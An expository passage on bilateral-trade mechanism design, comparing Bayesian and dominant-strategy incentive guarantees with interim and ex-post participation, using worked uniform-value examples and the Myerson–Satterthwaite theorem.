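(b² − s²)/2 + 1/4

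The budget balances exactly, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. To check that the mechanism is BIC, suppose a buyer with value b reports b′. She gets the object with probability b′ and pays b′²/2 + 1/12 on average, so her expected gain is:

b·b′ − b′²/2 − 1/12

The expected gain of a buyer with value b who reports b′ is largest when b′ = b. A seller with value s who reports s′ sells with probability 1 − s′ and receives 5/12 − s′²/2 on average. His expected gain, 5/12 − s′²/2 − s(1 − s′), is largest when s′ = s.

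Substituting the honest reports gives each type's expected gain:

U_B(b) = b²/2 − 1/12

U_S(s) = (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12

Both formulas average 1/12 over the trader's possible values, so the traders share the first best of 1/6 equally. Both would gladly sign before learning their values. But a buyer expects a loss if her value is below √(1/6), or about 0.408, and a seller expects a loss if his is above about 0.592. A buyer with value 0, for example, never gets the object and pays 1/12 on average. In about 65% of encounters, at least one trader would want to withdraw after learning their own value.

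Changing the fee only shifts the loss between the buyer and the seller. With a fee of c, the buyer with value 0 expects 1/6 − c and the seller with value 1 expects c − 1/3. These add up to −1/6 for any c, so at least one of them expects a loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite raised this objection to the mechanism in their introduction.

### Payments without a sale

A mechanism can satisfy interim IR and still make a trader pay for an object they do not get. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that their own payment rule does this.

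Their rule adds an amount that depends only on the buyer's report, subtracts one that depends only on the seller's, and adds a constant. In the uniform example, take the second-best trades, in which a sale occurs whenever b is at least s + 1/4. The buyer then pays:

A(b) − C(s) + 9/64

Here A(b) is (b² − 1/16)/2 for buyers with values above 1/4 and zero for the others. C(s) is s²/2 for sellers with values up to 3/4 and 9/32 for the others.

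A buyer with value 0 never trades, but she pays 9/64, or about 0.14, to a seller with value 0. If the seller's value is above about 0.53, the seller pays her instead. Her expected payment is exactly zero, so interim IR holds, but she loses money whenever the seller's value is below that threshold.

The split-the-difference auction has the same trades and gives every type the same expected gain, but its payments at individual profiles are quite different:

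| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Sale? | Buyer pays under Myerson and Satterthwaite's rule | Buyer pays under split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | No | −0.14 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The last row shows a second way to violate ex-post IR. Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's rule, a seller with value 0.7 must sell the object for 0.36. A published review of *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* states that all earlier payment rules for second-best trade had one of these two defects. That is too sweeping, since the split-the-difference auction was already known and has neither defect, at least for uniform priors.

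Losses of this kind also occur outside trade. In an example by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, two people make a joint decision, and one of them loses 13 with probability 3/5 or gains 41 with probability 2/5, depending on the other's type. His expected gain is 8.6, so interim IR holds for him, but more often than not he would have been better off staying out.

The expected-externality mechanism can satisfy interim IR if initial ownership is divided differently. Galavotti and colleagues study partners who own equal shares of an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most. With two partners and uniform values, the partner with the higher value pays the other half the difference between the squares of their values, as in bilateral trade without the fee. Even a partner with value 1/2, who has the least to gain, expects to be 1/24 better off, because he may end up as either buyer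 or seller.

Ex-post IR still fails. If the partners' values are 0.50 and 0.52, the first partner gives up a half share worth 0.25 to him and receives about 0.01. Galavotti and colleagues explain that the payment is close to zero whenever the two values are close, so a partner who narrowly loses the asset regrets having taken part.

### Checking the split-the-difference rule

The direct form of the split-the-difference auction has a sale at the price (s + b + 1/2)/3 whenever b is at least s + 1/4, and no payment otherwise. A trader can therefore lose only if a sale takes place at a bad price. The seller's gain from a sale is:

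(s + b + 1/2)/3 − s = (b − 2s + 1/2)/3

Since b is at least s + 1/4 in any sale, the seller's gain is at least (3/4 − s)/3. The seller never loses, because b cannot exceed 1 and a sale therefore requires s to be at most 3/4. The buyer's gain is (2b − s − 1/2)/3, which is at least (b − 1/4)/3 because s is at most b − 1/4. She never loses either, because a sale requires b to be at least 1/4. The price thus lies between the two values whenever they trade, and the mechanism is ex-post IR.

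The original sealed offers show why this works. A seller with a value below 3/4 asks for more than the object is worth to him, and a buyer with a value above 1/4 bids less than it is worth to her. But a seller with value 1 asks only 11/12. He cannot lose in equilibrium because no buyer bids more than 3/4. If a buyer mistakenly bid 1 in the original auction, this seller would have to sell at 23/24 and would lose 1/24. This cannot happen in the direct mechanism, because the highest value a buyer can report is 1, and the mediator turns that into a bid of 3/4.

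In a direct mechanism, ex-post IR protects an honest trader even if the other trader lies. The seller's gain depends on his own value and the two reports, but not on whether the buyer's report is true. So if an honest seller cannot lose when a buyer truthfully reports a value of 0.9, he also cannot lose when that report is false.

Many simple trading rules are ex-post IR. For example, if one trader names a price and the other accepts or refuses, neither has to trade at a loss. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) uses four classic mechanisms, including one in which each trader is equally likely to make such an offer, and all four satisfy ex-post IR and exact budget balance. The paper compares them with the second best, which only has to meet weaker guarantees, and this makes its positive results stronger.

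### Participation under every belief

*Mechanism Design*, a chapter of a computer science dissertation, notes that interim IR is guaranteed only if each trader's beliefs about the other match the prior. For example, if the buyer with value 0 believes that the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1/2, she expects to pay about 0.10 for nothing under Myerson and Satterthwaite's payment rule, so she stays away. In the split-the-difference auction, the same belief gave a buyer with value 1 a reason to lie, but it gives nobody a reason to stay out.

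Ex-post IR is equivalent to interim IR under every belief a trader might hold about the other. If the buyer never loses at any value the seller might have, she does not expect to lose, whatever probabilities she assigns to those values. Conversely, if she would lose at some seller value, she expects a loss when she is certain, or nearly certain, that the seller has that value.

DSIC relates to BIC in the same way. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved a similar equivalence in 1979 by considering opponents who send the same report regardless of their types.

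When traders who would not have traded anyway stay away, their absence can still change who trades. Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's rule, buyers with values below 1/4 never get the object and expect to break even exactly, so even slight pessimism about the payments would keep them away. The seller's incentive to be honest depends partly on these buyers, because the payment he collects from each of them falls as his reported value rises. If they stay away and pay nothing, his best report becomes 4s/3 instead of his true value s, as long as s is at most 9/16. A seller with value 0.3 would claim 0.4, and would then sell only to buyers with values of at least 0.65 instead of 0.55. Under the split-the-difference rule, these buyers pay nothing in any case, so their absence doesn't change the seller's incentives.

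Ex-post IR also makes attitudes to risk less important. A risk-averse buyer who only breaks even on average under Myerson and Satterthwaite's payments would refuse them even if she agreed with the prior, but she has no reason to refuse a mechanism in which she can never lose.

### Protection on average over a lottery

If the mechanism uses chance, a trader may have a nonnegative expected gain at every profile and still lose in some draws. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8, and at the reported profile she gets the object with probability 1/2 and always pays 0.3. She gains 0.1 on average, but she loses 0.3 if she doesn't get the object.

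The term "ex-post IR" has two meanings for randomised mechanisms. *Mechanism Design* uses it when no trader loses on average over the mechanism's draws, at any profile of values. Babaioff and colleagues call that condition "individual rationality" and use "ex-post" only when no trader loses in any draw. Neither condition averages over the other trader's value, so both are stronger than interim IR.

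An interim guarantee is easy to turn into an ex-post one. As Babaioff and colleagues explain, the designer can make payments conditional on a sale and divide the expected payments by the probability of a sale. In the example, the buyer then pays 0.6 if she gets the object and nothing otherwise. She still gains 0.1 on average, but now she either gains 0.2 or breaks even.

In general, individual rationality and no deficit together imply:

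s·x(s, b) ≤ p_S(s, b) ≤ p_B(s, b) ≤ b·x(s, b)

Dividing by x(s, b) shows that, whenever a sale occurs, the seller receives at least s, the buyer pays at most b, and there is still no deficit. If the probability of a sale is zero, both payments must be zero. The conversion leaves the trades and all expected payments unchanged, so honest reporting remains optimal on average over the lottery, though not necessarily in every draw.

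## How the guarantees rank, and when the stronger ones cost nothing

Pairing one incentive guarantee with one participation guarantee gives four combinations. The most demanding is DSIC with ex-post IR. Since DSIC implies BIC and ex-post IR implies interim IR, a mechanism that satisfies this combination also satisfies the other three. For the same reason, BIC with interim IR is the weakest combination, implied by each of the others.

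### One mechanism for each combination

The weaker guarantees don't imply the stronger ones. In the uniform example, each mechanism in the table satisfies the guarantees in its row and column but no stronger ones.

| | Interim IR | Ex-post IR |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | Split-the-difference, plus a side payment of (s − 1/2)(b − 1/2) | Split-the-difference |
| DSIC | VCG, plus a charge of s − 1/2 to the buyer | VCG |

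VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) is the usual name for the scheme that Ausubel and colleagues call the basic Groves mechanism. When b exceeds s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Each trader gains b − s from a sale and nothing otherwise, so VCG is ex-post IR as well as DSIC.

Now suppose the designer also charges the buyer s − 1/2, whether or not a sale takes place, so she receives money when s is below 1/2. The charge goes to whoever finances the mechanism, so it doesn't affect the seller's payoff, and the buyer can't change it through her report. The mechanism therefore remains DSIC. The charge averages zero over the seller's possible values, so a buyer with value b still expects to gain b²/2 and interim IR holds. But a buyer with value 0.2 who meets a seller with value 0.9 pays 0.4 and gets nothing, which violates ex-post IR.

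The split-the-difference rule has the opposite combination, ex-post IR but only BIC. To obtain a mechanism with only the two weaker guarantees, we can add to this rule a side payment of (s − 1/2)(b − 1/2) from the buyer to the seller, whether or not a sale takes place. Whatever either trader reports, the side payment averages zero over the other's values, so expected payments don't change, and BIC and interim IR still hold. Ex-post IR fails, however, because when both values are 0, the buyer pays 1/4 without getting the object. DSIC fails too, because if that buyer knew the seller's value was 0, she could claim a value of 0.2 and pay only 0.15.

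Neither of the two mixed combinations is stronger than the other. Split-the-difference satisfies BIC and ex-post IR but not DSIC, while VCG with the extra charge satisfies DSIC and interim IR but not ex-post IR. A designer who can add only one stronger guarantee must decide whether he worries more about traders lying because they have unexpected beliefs or about traders losing money.

A stronger guarantee rules out some mechanisms, so it cannot raise the maximum gains from trade. It lowers the maximum only if it rules out all the best mechanisms. Whether that happens depends mostly on the budget constraint.

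### Efficient trade with a subsidy

If someone is willing to subsidise it, VCG achieves the first best with both stronger guarantees. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, trace the idea to William Vickrey's 1961 auction and Edward Clarke's 1971 procedure for funding public goods, both of which Theodore Groves generalised in 1973. Each participant pays for the effect his or her report has on everyone else. If the buyer had reported 0, the seller would have kept an object worth s to him, so she pays s. If the seller had reported 1, the buyer would have gone without an object worth b to her, so he receives b.

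VCG needs an expected subsidy of 1/6 in the uniform example, and no efficient mechanism that is only BIC and interim IR can need less. Krishna and Perry proved that, among all efficient mechanisms that are BIC and interim IR, VCG collects the largest expected payment from each trader. These mechanisms all produce the same trades, so each trader's expected gain can differ between them only by a constant. Under VCG, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 gain nothing. If a designer collected more from either trader on average, one of these two types would expect a loss.

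Considering incentives alone, Williams (1999) proved in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* that every efficient BIC mechanism gives each type the same expected gain as some Groves mechanism. In bilateral trade, a Groves mechanism uses the VCG payments and may add to each trader's payment an amount that depends only on the other trader's report.

With a fee of 1/4, the expected-externality mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet gives every type 1/12 less than VCG does on average. If the designer instead runs VCG and charges each trader an entry fee of 1/12, every type expects the same gain as under the expected-externality mechanism. The two fees add up to 1/6, which covers the average deficit. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, and the designer gives up only exact budget balance. Low-value buyers and high-value sellers still expect to lose, so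 moving to dominant strategies leaves the participation problem unchanged.

Two other papers include participation. *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms* (Makowski and Mezzetti, 1994) characterises two classes of efficient mechanisms. One class combines BIC and interim IR with exact budget balance, and the other combines DSIC and ex-post IR with budget balance only on average. *Payoff equivalence between Bayesian and ex post individually rational dominant strategy mechanisms* (Kosmopoulou, 1999) shows that for any mechanism in the Bayesian class, some mechanism in the dominant-strategy class gives every type the same expected gain.

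Krishna and Perry show that if VCG has an expected surplus, the designer can switch to the expected-externality payments, which balance exactly, and then add fixed transfers between the participants so that every type is willing to take part. An efficient designer who chooses dominant strategies and ex-post participation therefore gives up only exact balance.

For one seller and one buyer with overlapping ranges of values, though, both classes are empty, because VCG runs an expected deficit and every other efficient mechanism that is BIC and interim IR runs one at least as large. Here the theorems mainly shorten impossibility proofs. We have to look at inefficient mechanisms to find out whether the stronger guarantees reduce the trade attainable without a subsidy.

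### The second best with dominant strategies

In the uniform example, the split-the-difference rule achieves the second best. A sale occurs whenever b is at least s + 1/4, and the expected gains are 9/64, or about 0.141.

A dominant-strategy mechanism can produce the same sales if the buyer pays her threshold, s + 1/4, and the seller receives his, b − 1/4. This mechanism is also ex-post IR, because neither trader pays or receives anything without a sale, and in a sale the buyer pays at most b and the seller receives at least s.

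The buyer's payment exceeds the seller's receipt by:

(s + 1/4) − (b − 1/4) = 1/2 − (b − s)

The mechanism therefore has a surplus if the gains from a sale are below 1/2 and a deficit if they are above 1/2. The table compares it with the split-the-difference rule for a few pairs of values.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Split-the-difference price | Buyer pays threshold | Seller receives threshold | Surplus |
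|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

On average, the surpluses and deficits cancel exactly. If d stands for b − s, the density of d between 0 and 1 is 1 − d, so the expected surplus is:

∫ (1/2 − d)(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1

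The sales with d below 1/2 contribute 1/48 and those with d above 1/2 contribute −1/48. Surpluses occur in 5/32 of encounters and deficits in 4/32, but the deficits are larger.

The same result follows without integrating. The threshold mechanism produces the same sales as the split-the-difference rule, and both give zero gain to a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1. The integral formulas for BIC then imply that every type expects the same gain under both. For example, a buyer with value 1 pays 15/32 on average under either mechanism. The traders' expected gains add up to 9/64, which equals the expected surplus from the sales, so the financier breaks even on average.

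The most demanding combination of guarantees therefore achieves the same 9/64 as the least demanding. The two mixed combinations lie between them, so they achieve it too. In the uniform example, when the budget only has to balance on average, requiring dominant strategies, ex-post participation or both does not reduce trade.

How much this is worth depends on the financier. In a single encounter, the surplus or deficit has a standard deviation of 3/32, which is large compared with the expected gains of 9/64. Over 10,000 independent encounters, the financier's total would typically be within about 9 of zero, while the traders would gain about 1,400. A trading platform could easily absorb that, but someone financing a single sale between two neighbours might have to contribute as much as 1/2.

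The financier also has to know the prior. Kosmopoulou presents her equivalence as a way to avoid assuming that the priors are common knowledge, and it does this for the traders, who need no beliefs under dominant strategies. But the budget balances on average only if the designer has the distributions right. If he sets the thresholds for the uniform example when the seller's value is actually uniform between 0 and 1/2 and the buyer's is uniform between 1/2 and 1, sales with large gains are more common than he expected. The mechanism then loses 1/24 per encounter on average, or more than 400 over 10,000 encounters. Under the split-the-difference rule, the same mistake could never produce a deficit, but traders who knew the true distributions would have a reason to lie.

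### The general equivalence

Under the second-best rule, raising b or lowering s never prevents a sale, so the designer could keep the same sales and change only the payments. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, credit Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein with showing in 1992 that changing only the payments generally fails for rules without that property. For such rules, the designer has to change who trades.

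Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, found that any Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism in the standard model with independent private values has a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible counterpart. The counterpart gives every type the same expected probability of trade and the same expected payment.

Consider again the rule under which the $0 seller trades only with the $2 buyer and the $1 seller only with the $3 buyer, always at $1.50. With all four pairs equally likely, it is BIC, but no payments can make it DSIC. Now let the probabilities of trade vary with a number e between 0 and 1:

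| | $2 buyer | $3 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 seller | 1 − e | e |
| $1 seller | e | 1 − e |

The original rule has e = 0. For any e, each of the four types trades half the time on average. Under DSIC, the higher-value buyer must trade with each seller at least as often as the lower-value buyer does. This requires e to be at least 1/2 for the $0 seller and at most 1/2 for the $1 seller, so e must be 1/2 and every pair trades with probability 1/2. If a coin toss decides whether they trade at $1.50, honesty is a dominant strategy.

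Every type expects the same gain under both rules. The $0 seller, for example, expects $0.75. The expected gains from trade are also the same, because they depend only on each type's average probability of trade. They equal the buyer's value times her average probability of trade, averaged over her types, minus the seller's cost times his average probability of trade, averaged over his types. Under the original rule, two of the four pairs trade and gain $2 each, for an average of $1. Under the coin toss, each pair trades half the time, and the possible gains of $2, $3, $1 and $2 average $2, so the expected gain is also $1.

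The equivalence preserves a rule's faults as well as its merits. In this example, a fixed price of $1.50 without the coin toss would realise all the gains from trade, which average $2. The example also shows why the designer needs lotteries, since without them only e = 0 and e = 1 are available, and neither is DSIC.

### How the construction works

Gershkov and colleagues extended the equivalence from single-object auctions to a much broader class of problems, including bilateral trade. They assume that participants are risk neutral, that each participant's value for any outcome is linear in a single number that only they know, and that these numbers are independent. The replacement mechanism preserves every type's expected gain and the expected total surplus. Because the expected surplus is unchanged, the designer doesn't have to put in extra money to match the expected gains.

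Their proof uses the most even rule that gives each type the same average probability of trade as the original, meaning the one with the smallest average squared probability. In the example with four types, the four squares sum to 2(1 − e)² + 2e², which is smallest at e = 1/2.

To see why this produces a DSIC rule, suppose that all values are equally likely and that, for some seller report, a higher-value buyer trades less often than a lower-value one. On average over the seller's reports, she trades at least as often, because the original rule is BIC. So there must be another seller report for which she trades more often. The designer can then make four small changes of equal size:

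- With the seller report where the order is wrong, he shifts some probability of trade from the lower-value buyer to the higher-value one.
- With the other seller report, he shifts the same amount from the higher-value buyer to the lower-value one.

Both buyers and both sellers still trade as often on average as before, but the probabilities in each pair are closer together, so the sum of squares is lower. A rule with the smallest sum of squares therefore cannot have a pair in the wrong order. The same argument works for the seller. Gershkov and colleagues adapted this method from a 1991 theorem by Gutmann and coauthors, which is related to the mathematics of medical tomography, and extended it to unequal probabilities and continuous values.

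A simpler approach would be to multiply the two traders' average probabilities of trade and divide by the overall probability of trade. This gives the right averages and never puts a pair in the wrong order, but the resulting probabilities can exceed 1. With the second-best sales in the uniform example, the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 1 each trade with probability 3/4, and the overall probability of trade is 9/32, so they would have to trade with each other with probability 2.

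Given the new rule, DSIC determines the payments except for the gain of the most reluctant type, the lowest-value buyer or the highest-value seller. Gershkov and colleagues spread this type's expected gain over the other trader's reports in proportion to the probability of trade at each report. If this type expects no loss under the original mechanism, it has no loss under the new one whatever the other trader reports, on average over the mechanism's lottery. The other types gain at least as much, so the new mechanism is ex-post IR exactly when the original is interim IR.

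The result for the uniform example holds for any independent distributions. If the budget only has to balance on average, a designer can achieve the same gains from trade with DSIC and ex-post IR as with BIC and interim IR.

### Where the equivalence stops

The construction preserves only averages, which matters to a designer who cares about particular sales. Gershkov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who awards an innovation to one of two firms. Each firm's value is its cost reduction, uniform between 0 and 1. To keep the winner from driving its rival out of the market, the regulator makes no award if the values differ by more than 1/2, and otherwise chooses the firm with the higher value. This rule is BIC but not DSIC, because a firm might understate its value to stay close to its rival. In the DSIC replacement, a firm with value v wins with probability v or 1/2, whichever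 is smaller, regardless of its rival's value. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger firm now wins half of the time, although the regulator wanted no award in that case.

The equivalence can also fail when participants' types cannot each be described by a single number. Whitmeyer showed that this failure requires at least three types and three prizes. A bilateral sale has only two prizes, because a trader either ends up with the object or does not. In Whitmeyer's counterexample with three types and three alternatives, a BIC mechanism generates an expected surplus of 2/3, while a DSIC mechanism that gives each type the same expected gain as the BIC mechanism can generate at most 5/9.

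With several objects, the loss can be much smaller. Gershkov and colleagues consider an auction of two identical units to two bidders. Each bidder's values for a first and a second unit are (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), with equal probability. The seller's highest expected revenue is 191/45 with a BIC mechanism and 190/45 with a DSIC one, a difference of about half a percent. They also give examples where the equivalence fails because one bidder's information affects the other's value, and cite another where it fails because the bidders' types are correlated.

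Extending the equivalence to ex-post participation also requires that the type most reluctant to participate be the same whatever the other party's value. Bilateral trade satisfies this condition because a buyer with value 0 is the most reluctant buyer no matter which seller she meets. When two partners each own half of an asset, the most reluctant type depends on the other partner's value, so the equivalence fails.

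Suppose the partners' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the whole asset should go to whoever values it more. As discussed earlier, the expected-externality mechanism achieves this with BIC, interim IR and exact balance. Under dominant strategies, each partner's total payoff must equal the higher of the two values, minus a charge that depends only on the other partner's report. Staying out is worth half of a partner's own value. If the other partner reports v, the gain from taking part, before subtracting the charge, is smallest when a partner's own value is also v, where it equals v/2. Ex-post IR therefore limits the charge to v/2. The two charges together raise at most 1/2 on average, but the mechanism must pay the losing partner the winner's value, which averages 2/3, so it runs a deficit on average.

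Because of the deficit of 1/6, no efficient mechanism for these partners can be DSIC and ex-post IR and also balance its budget on average. Galavotti and colleagues note that Kosmopoulou proved her equivalence in a restricted environment, and the partnership example shows that some restriction is necessary.

### Why the budget no longer balances at every profile

The equivalence preserves each trader's expected payment, so a budget that balances on average still does. But the original mechanism may balance the budget exactly while its DSIC counterpart does not. Under BIC, the designer can balance the budget with adjustments that depend on both reports, such as the side payment (s − 1/2)(b − 1/2). Yenmez (2009) shows in *Incentive Compatible Market Design with an Application to Matching with Wages* that an adjustment to a trader's payment cannot depend on that trader's own report under DSIC.

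In the second-best sales of the uniform example, the designer can move from the threshold payments to the split-the-difference price by adding (b − 2s − 1/4)/3 to the buyer's payment in each sale. A buyer with value b buys from sellers with values between 0 and b − 1/4, which average half of b − 1/4, so the adjustment averages zero for every b. The designer also adds (s − 2b + 5/4)/3 to the seller's receipt, which averages zero for every s. The buyer's payment then equals the seller's receipt in every sale, but the buyer's adjustment depends on b, so she now has a reason to misreport if she knows s.

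Could some other adjustment balance the budget exactly and keep dominant strategies? Suppose the designer adds an amount h(s) to the buyer's payment and an amount k(b) to the seller's receipt. If G(s, b) is the mechanism's surplus before these changes, exact balance requires, at every profile:

G(s, b) + h(s) − k(b) = 0

Now take two seller values, s and s′, and two buyer values, b and b′. Adding the equations for (s, b) and (s′, b′) and subtracting those for (s, b′) and (s′, b) eliminates both h and k, since each of their values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is:

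G(s, b) + G(s′, b′) − G(s, b′) − G(s′, b) = 0

Yenmez generalized this condition to any number of participants and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient. The condition does not involve participation, so when it fails, allowing traders to lose money would not help the designer.

The threshold mechanism fails this condition. Let both traders' values be 0 or 1. A sale happens only when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 1, and the mechanism then runs a deficit of 1/2. The other three profiles have no sale and no payment, so the four terms add up to −1/2 instead of zero. VCG also fails, with a deficit of 1 at the profile with a sale and none at the other three.

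A fixed price passes because the buyer pays what the seller receives and G is zero everywhere. The coin toss at $1.50 passes for the same reason, so it is an unusual case where the DSIC replacement also balances exactly. Babaioff and colleagues point out that a general method for turning balance on average into exact balance is known under BIC but not under DSIC. If the budget must balance exactly, the only mechanisms that satisfy DSIC and individual rationality are posted prices and lotteries over them. In the uniform example, the best of these is a price of 1/2, which yields expected gains of 1/8 instead of 9/64.

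## What Bayesian incentives and interim participation allow: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

BIC with interim IR is the weakest of the four combinations of guarantees, so no other combination can achieve more trade without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that even this combination falls short of the first best and showed how to calculate the shortfall.

Vickrey had found that a trading procedure without a subsidy cannot both be efficient and make honesty a dominant strategy. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's expected-externality mechanism avoided this problem by requiring only BIC, but it left some types expecting a loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether BIC would still be enough if every type had to be willing to take part.

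### The theorem

The theorem has seven premises:

- The two values are independent.
- Each trader's value has a positive probability density everywhere between a lowest and a highest value, so there are no gaps.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both traders are risk neutral, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.
- The mechanism is BIC.
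- It is interim IR.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

Under these premises, no mechanism can arrange a sale whenever b exceeds s and avoid one whenever s exceeds b. By the revelation principle, the same is true of every equilibrium of every bargaining game that either trader can refuse to play. The result contrasts with Ronald Coase's claim that people will bargain to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and transaction costs are zero. Here property rights are clear, and private information alone prevents efficiency.

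### Adding up the information rents

The proof compares the gains from trade with the information rents that the mechanism must leave to the traders. Let F_B(t) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most t, with density f_B, and define F_S and f_S in the same way for the seller. Let b₀ be the buyer's lowest possible value and s₁ the seller's highest.

Under BIC, a buyer's expected gain is U_B(b₀) plus the integral of X_B(t) from b₀ up to her own value. The chance of trade at any value t therefore adds to the gain of every buyer with a value above t, and the buyer's value is above t with probability 1 − F_B(t). Averaging over all buyers, and doing the same for sellers, gives:

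E[U_B(b)] = U_B(b₀) + ∫ X_B(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt

E[U_S(s)] = U_S(s₁) + ∫ X_S(t)F_S(t) dt

Whatever part of the gains from trade the traders do not receive is the budget surplus. Subtracting their expected gains from the expected gains from trade and rearranging, we get:

expected surplus + U_B(b₀) + U_S(s₁) = E[(v_B(b) − v_S(s))·x(s, b)]

where

v_B(b) = b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b)

v_S(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s)

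Economists call v_B and v_S virtual values, which are the traders' values corrected for information rents. If the designer sells more often to buyers with value b, each extra sale creates gains of b, but he must also leave more surplus to every buyer with a higher value. The fraction in v_B measures this cost.

Interim IR makes U_B(b₀) and U_S(s₁) nonnegative, and the surplus cannot be negative without a subsidy, so the right-hand side of the equation must be at least zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved the converse. If the right-hand side is at least zero, and if X_B never falls as b rises and X_S never rises as s rises, then some payment rule makes the trades BIC and interim IR without a subsidy.

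In the uniform example, v_B(b) is 2b − 1 and v_S(s) is 2s, so the condition is:

E[(2b − 1 − 2s)·x(s, b)] ≥ 0

Dividing by twice the probability of a sale shows that b − s must average at least 1/2 over the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average would be only 1/3, so efficient trade is impossible.

A fixed price p meets the condition exactly. Buyers who accept it have an average value of (1 + p)/2 and sellers who accept it have an average value of p/2, so the difference is 1/2 whatever p is. Efficient trade fails the condition because it includes too many sales with small gains. For example, a sale between a seller with value 0.5 and a buyer with value 0.6 creates a gain of 0.1, but the difference between their virtual values is −0.8. Including such sales makes it more tempting for low-value sellers and high-value buyers to pretend to be less eager, so the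 mechanism has to pay them more to be honest.

### The smallest subsidy

If every worthwhile sale takes place, a buyer with value t trades with every seller whose value is below t, so X_B(t) = F_S(t). Similarly, X_S(t) = 1 − F_B(t). The buyers' and sellers' rents are then both integrals of F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)), the probability that s < t < b.

The expected gains from trade are also an integral of this quantity. The gain from a sale is the length of the interval from s to b, and the average length is the integral, over all t, of the probability that the interval contains t.

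The buyers' rents cover all values of t above b₀, while the sellers' rents cover all values below s₁. Together they count the values between b₀ and s₁ twice, but the gains from trade count them only once. The gains are therefore too small to pay the rents, and the shortfall is:

∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt, from t = b₀ to t = s₁

If the ranges overlap, this integral is positive. Without a subsidy, U_B(b₀) and U_S(s₁) would then have a negative sum, so either the lowest-value buyer or the highest-value seller would expect a loss. The integral is also the smallest expected subsidy that makes efficient trade possible, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that letting the subsidy vary with the reports does not lower this minimum.

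In the uniform example, the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, the same as the VCG deficit. For other ranges, the designer can reduce the VCG deficit by charging the buyer at least b₀ and paying the seller at most s₁. For each sale, the designer then supplies only the part of the interval from s to b that lies between b₀ and s₁. The average of this amount equals the minimum subsidy, so dominant-strategy incentives and ex-post participation need no more outside money on average than Bayesian incentives and interim participation.

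The theorem holds however small the overlap between the seller's and buyer's possible values, but the gains lost without a subsidy can be small too. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9. Efficient trade needs a subsidy of about 0.09, a tenth of the expected gains from trade. Without a subsidy, a fixed price of 0.95 would still realise about 95% of those gains.

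### The second best

Without a subsidy, the designer has to decide which worthwhile sales to give up. In the uniform example, he maximises the expected gains, E[(b − s)·x(s, b)], subject to the condition on virtual values.

Suppose that he counts each dollar of budget surplus as worth λ dollars of gains from trade. He should then arrange a sale whenever:

(b − s) + λ(2b − 1 − 2s) ≥ 0

This depends only on the difference between the two values, so the best rule has a sale whenever b is at least s + k, where k = λ/(1 + 2λ). If the buyer with value 0 and the seller with value 1 gain nothing, the expected budget surplus under this rule is:

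(1 − k)²(4k − 1)/6

A larger k gives up more sales but improves the budget, up to k = 1/2:

| Required difference k | Probability of a sale | Expected gains from trade | Expected budget surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.383 | 0.160 | −0.064 |
| 1/4 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

Raising k from 0 to 1/8 reduces the expected gains by about 4% and the deficit by more than 60%. At k = 1/4 the deficit disappears, and the expected gains are 9/64, or 84% of the first best. The rule then prevents 44% of the worthwhile sales, but each of these would have produced a gain of less than 1/4. The surplus is largest at k = 1/2, the rule that Myerson and Satterthwaite's profit-maximising broker chooses.

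At k = 1/4, the corresponding λ is 1/2. No other rule that satisfies the condition on virtual values can do better. For any such rule, E[(2b − 1 − 2s)·x(s, b)] is not negative, so the expected gains are at most the sum of those gains and half of this expectation. The rule with k = 1/4 maximises this sum, and for that rule the second term is zero. λ also measures how much a small subsidy could increase the gains from trade. If an outsider contributed one cent per encounter, the designer could lower k slightly and increase the gains by about half a cent.

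Myerson and Satterthwaite solved the problem in the same way for other distributions. Their rule has a sale whenever:

b − α(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) ≥ s + α·F_S(s)/f_S(s)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives efficient trade, and α = 1 gives the broker's rule. The second best uses the smallest α for which the budget balances, which is 1/3 in the uniform example. This solution assumes that virtual values rise with the traders' true values. For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite refer to methods Myerson developed for auctions. The 84% figure is also specific to the uniform example, but Liu and colleagues proved that the second best is at least half of the first best for any independent distributions with finite expected gains.

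### Why the split-the-difference auction reaches the second best

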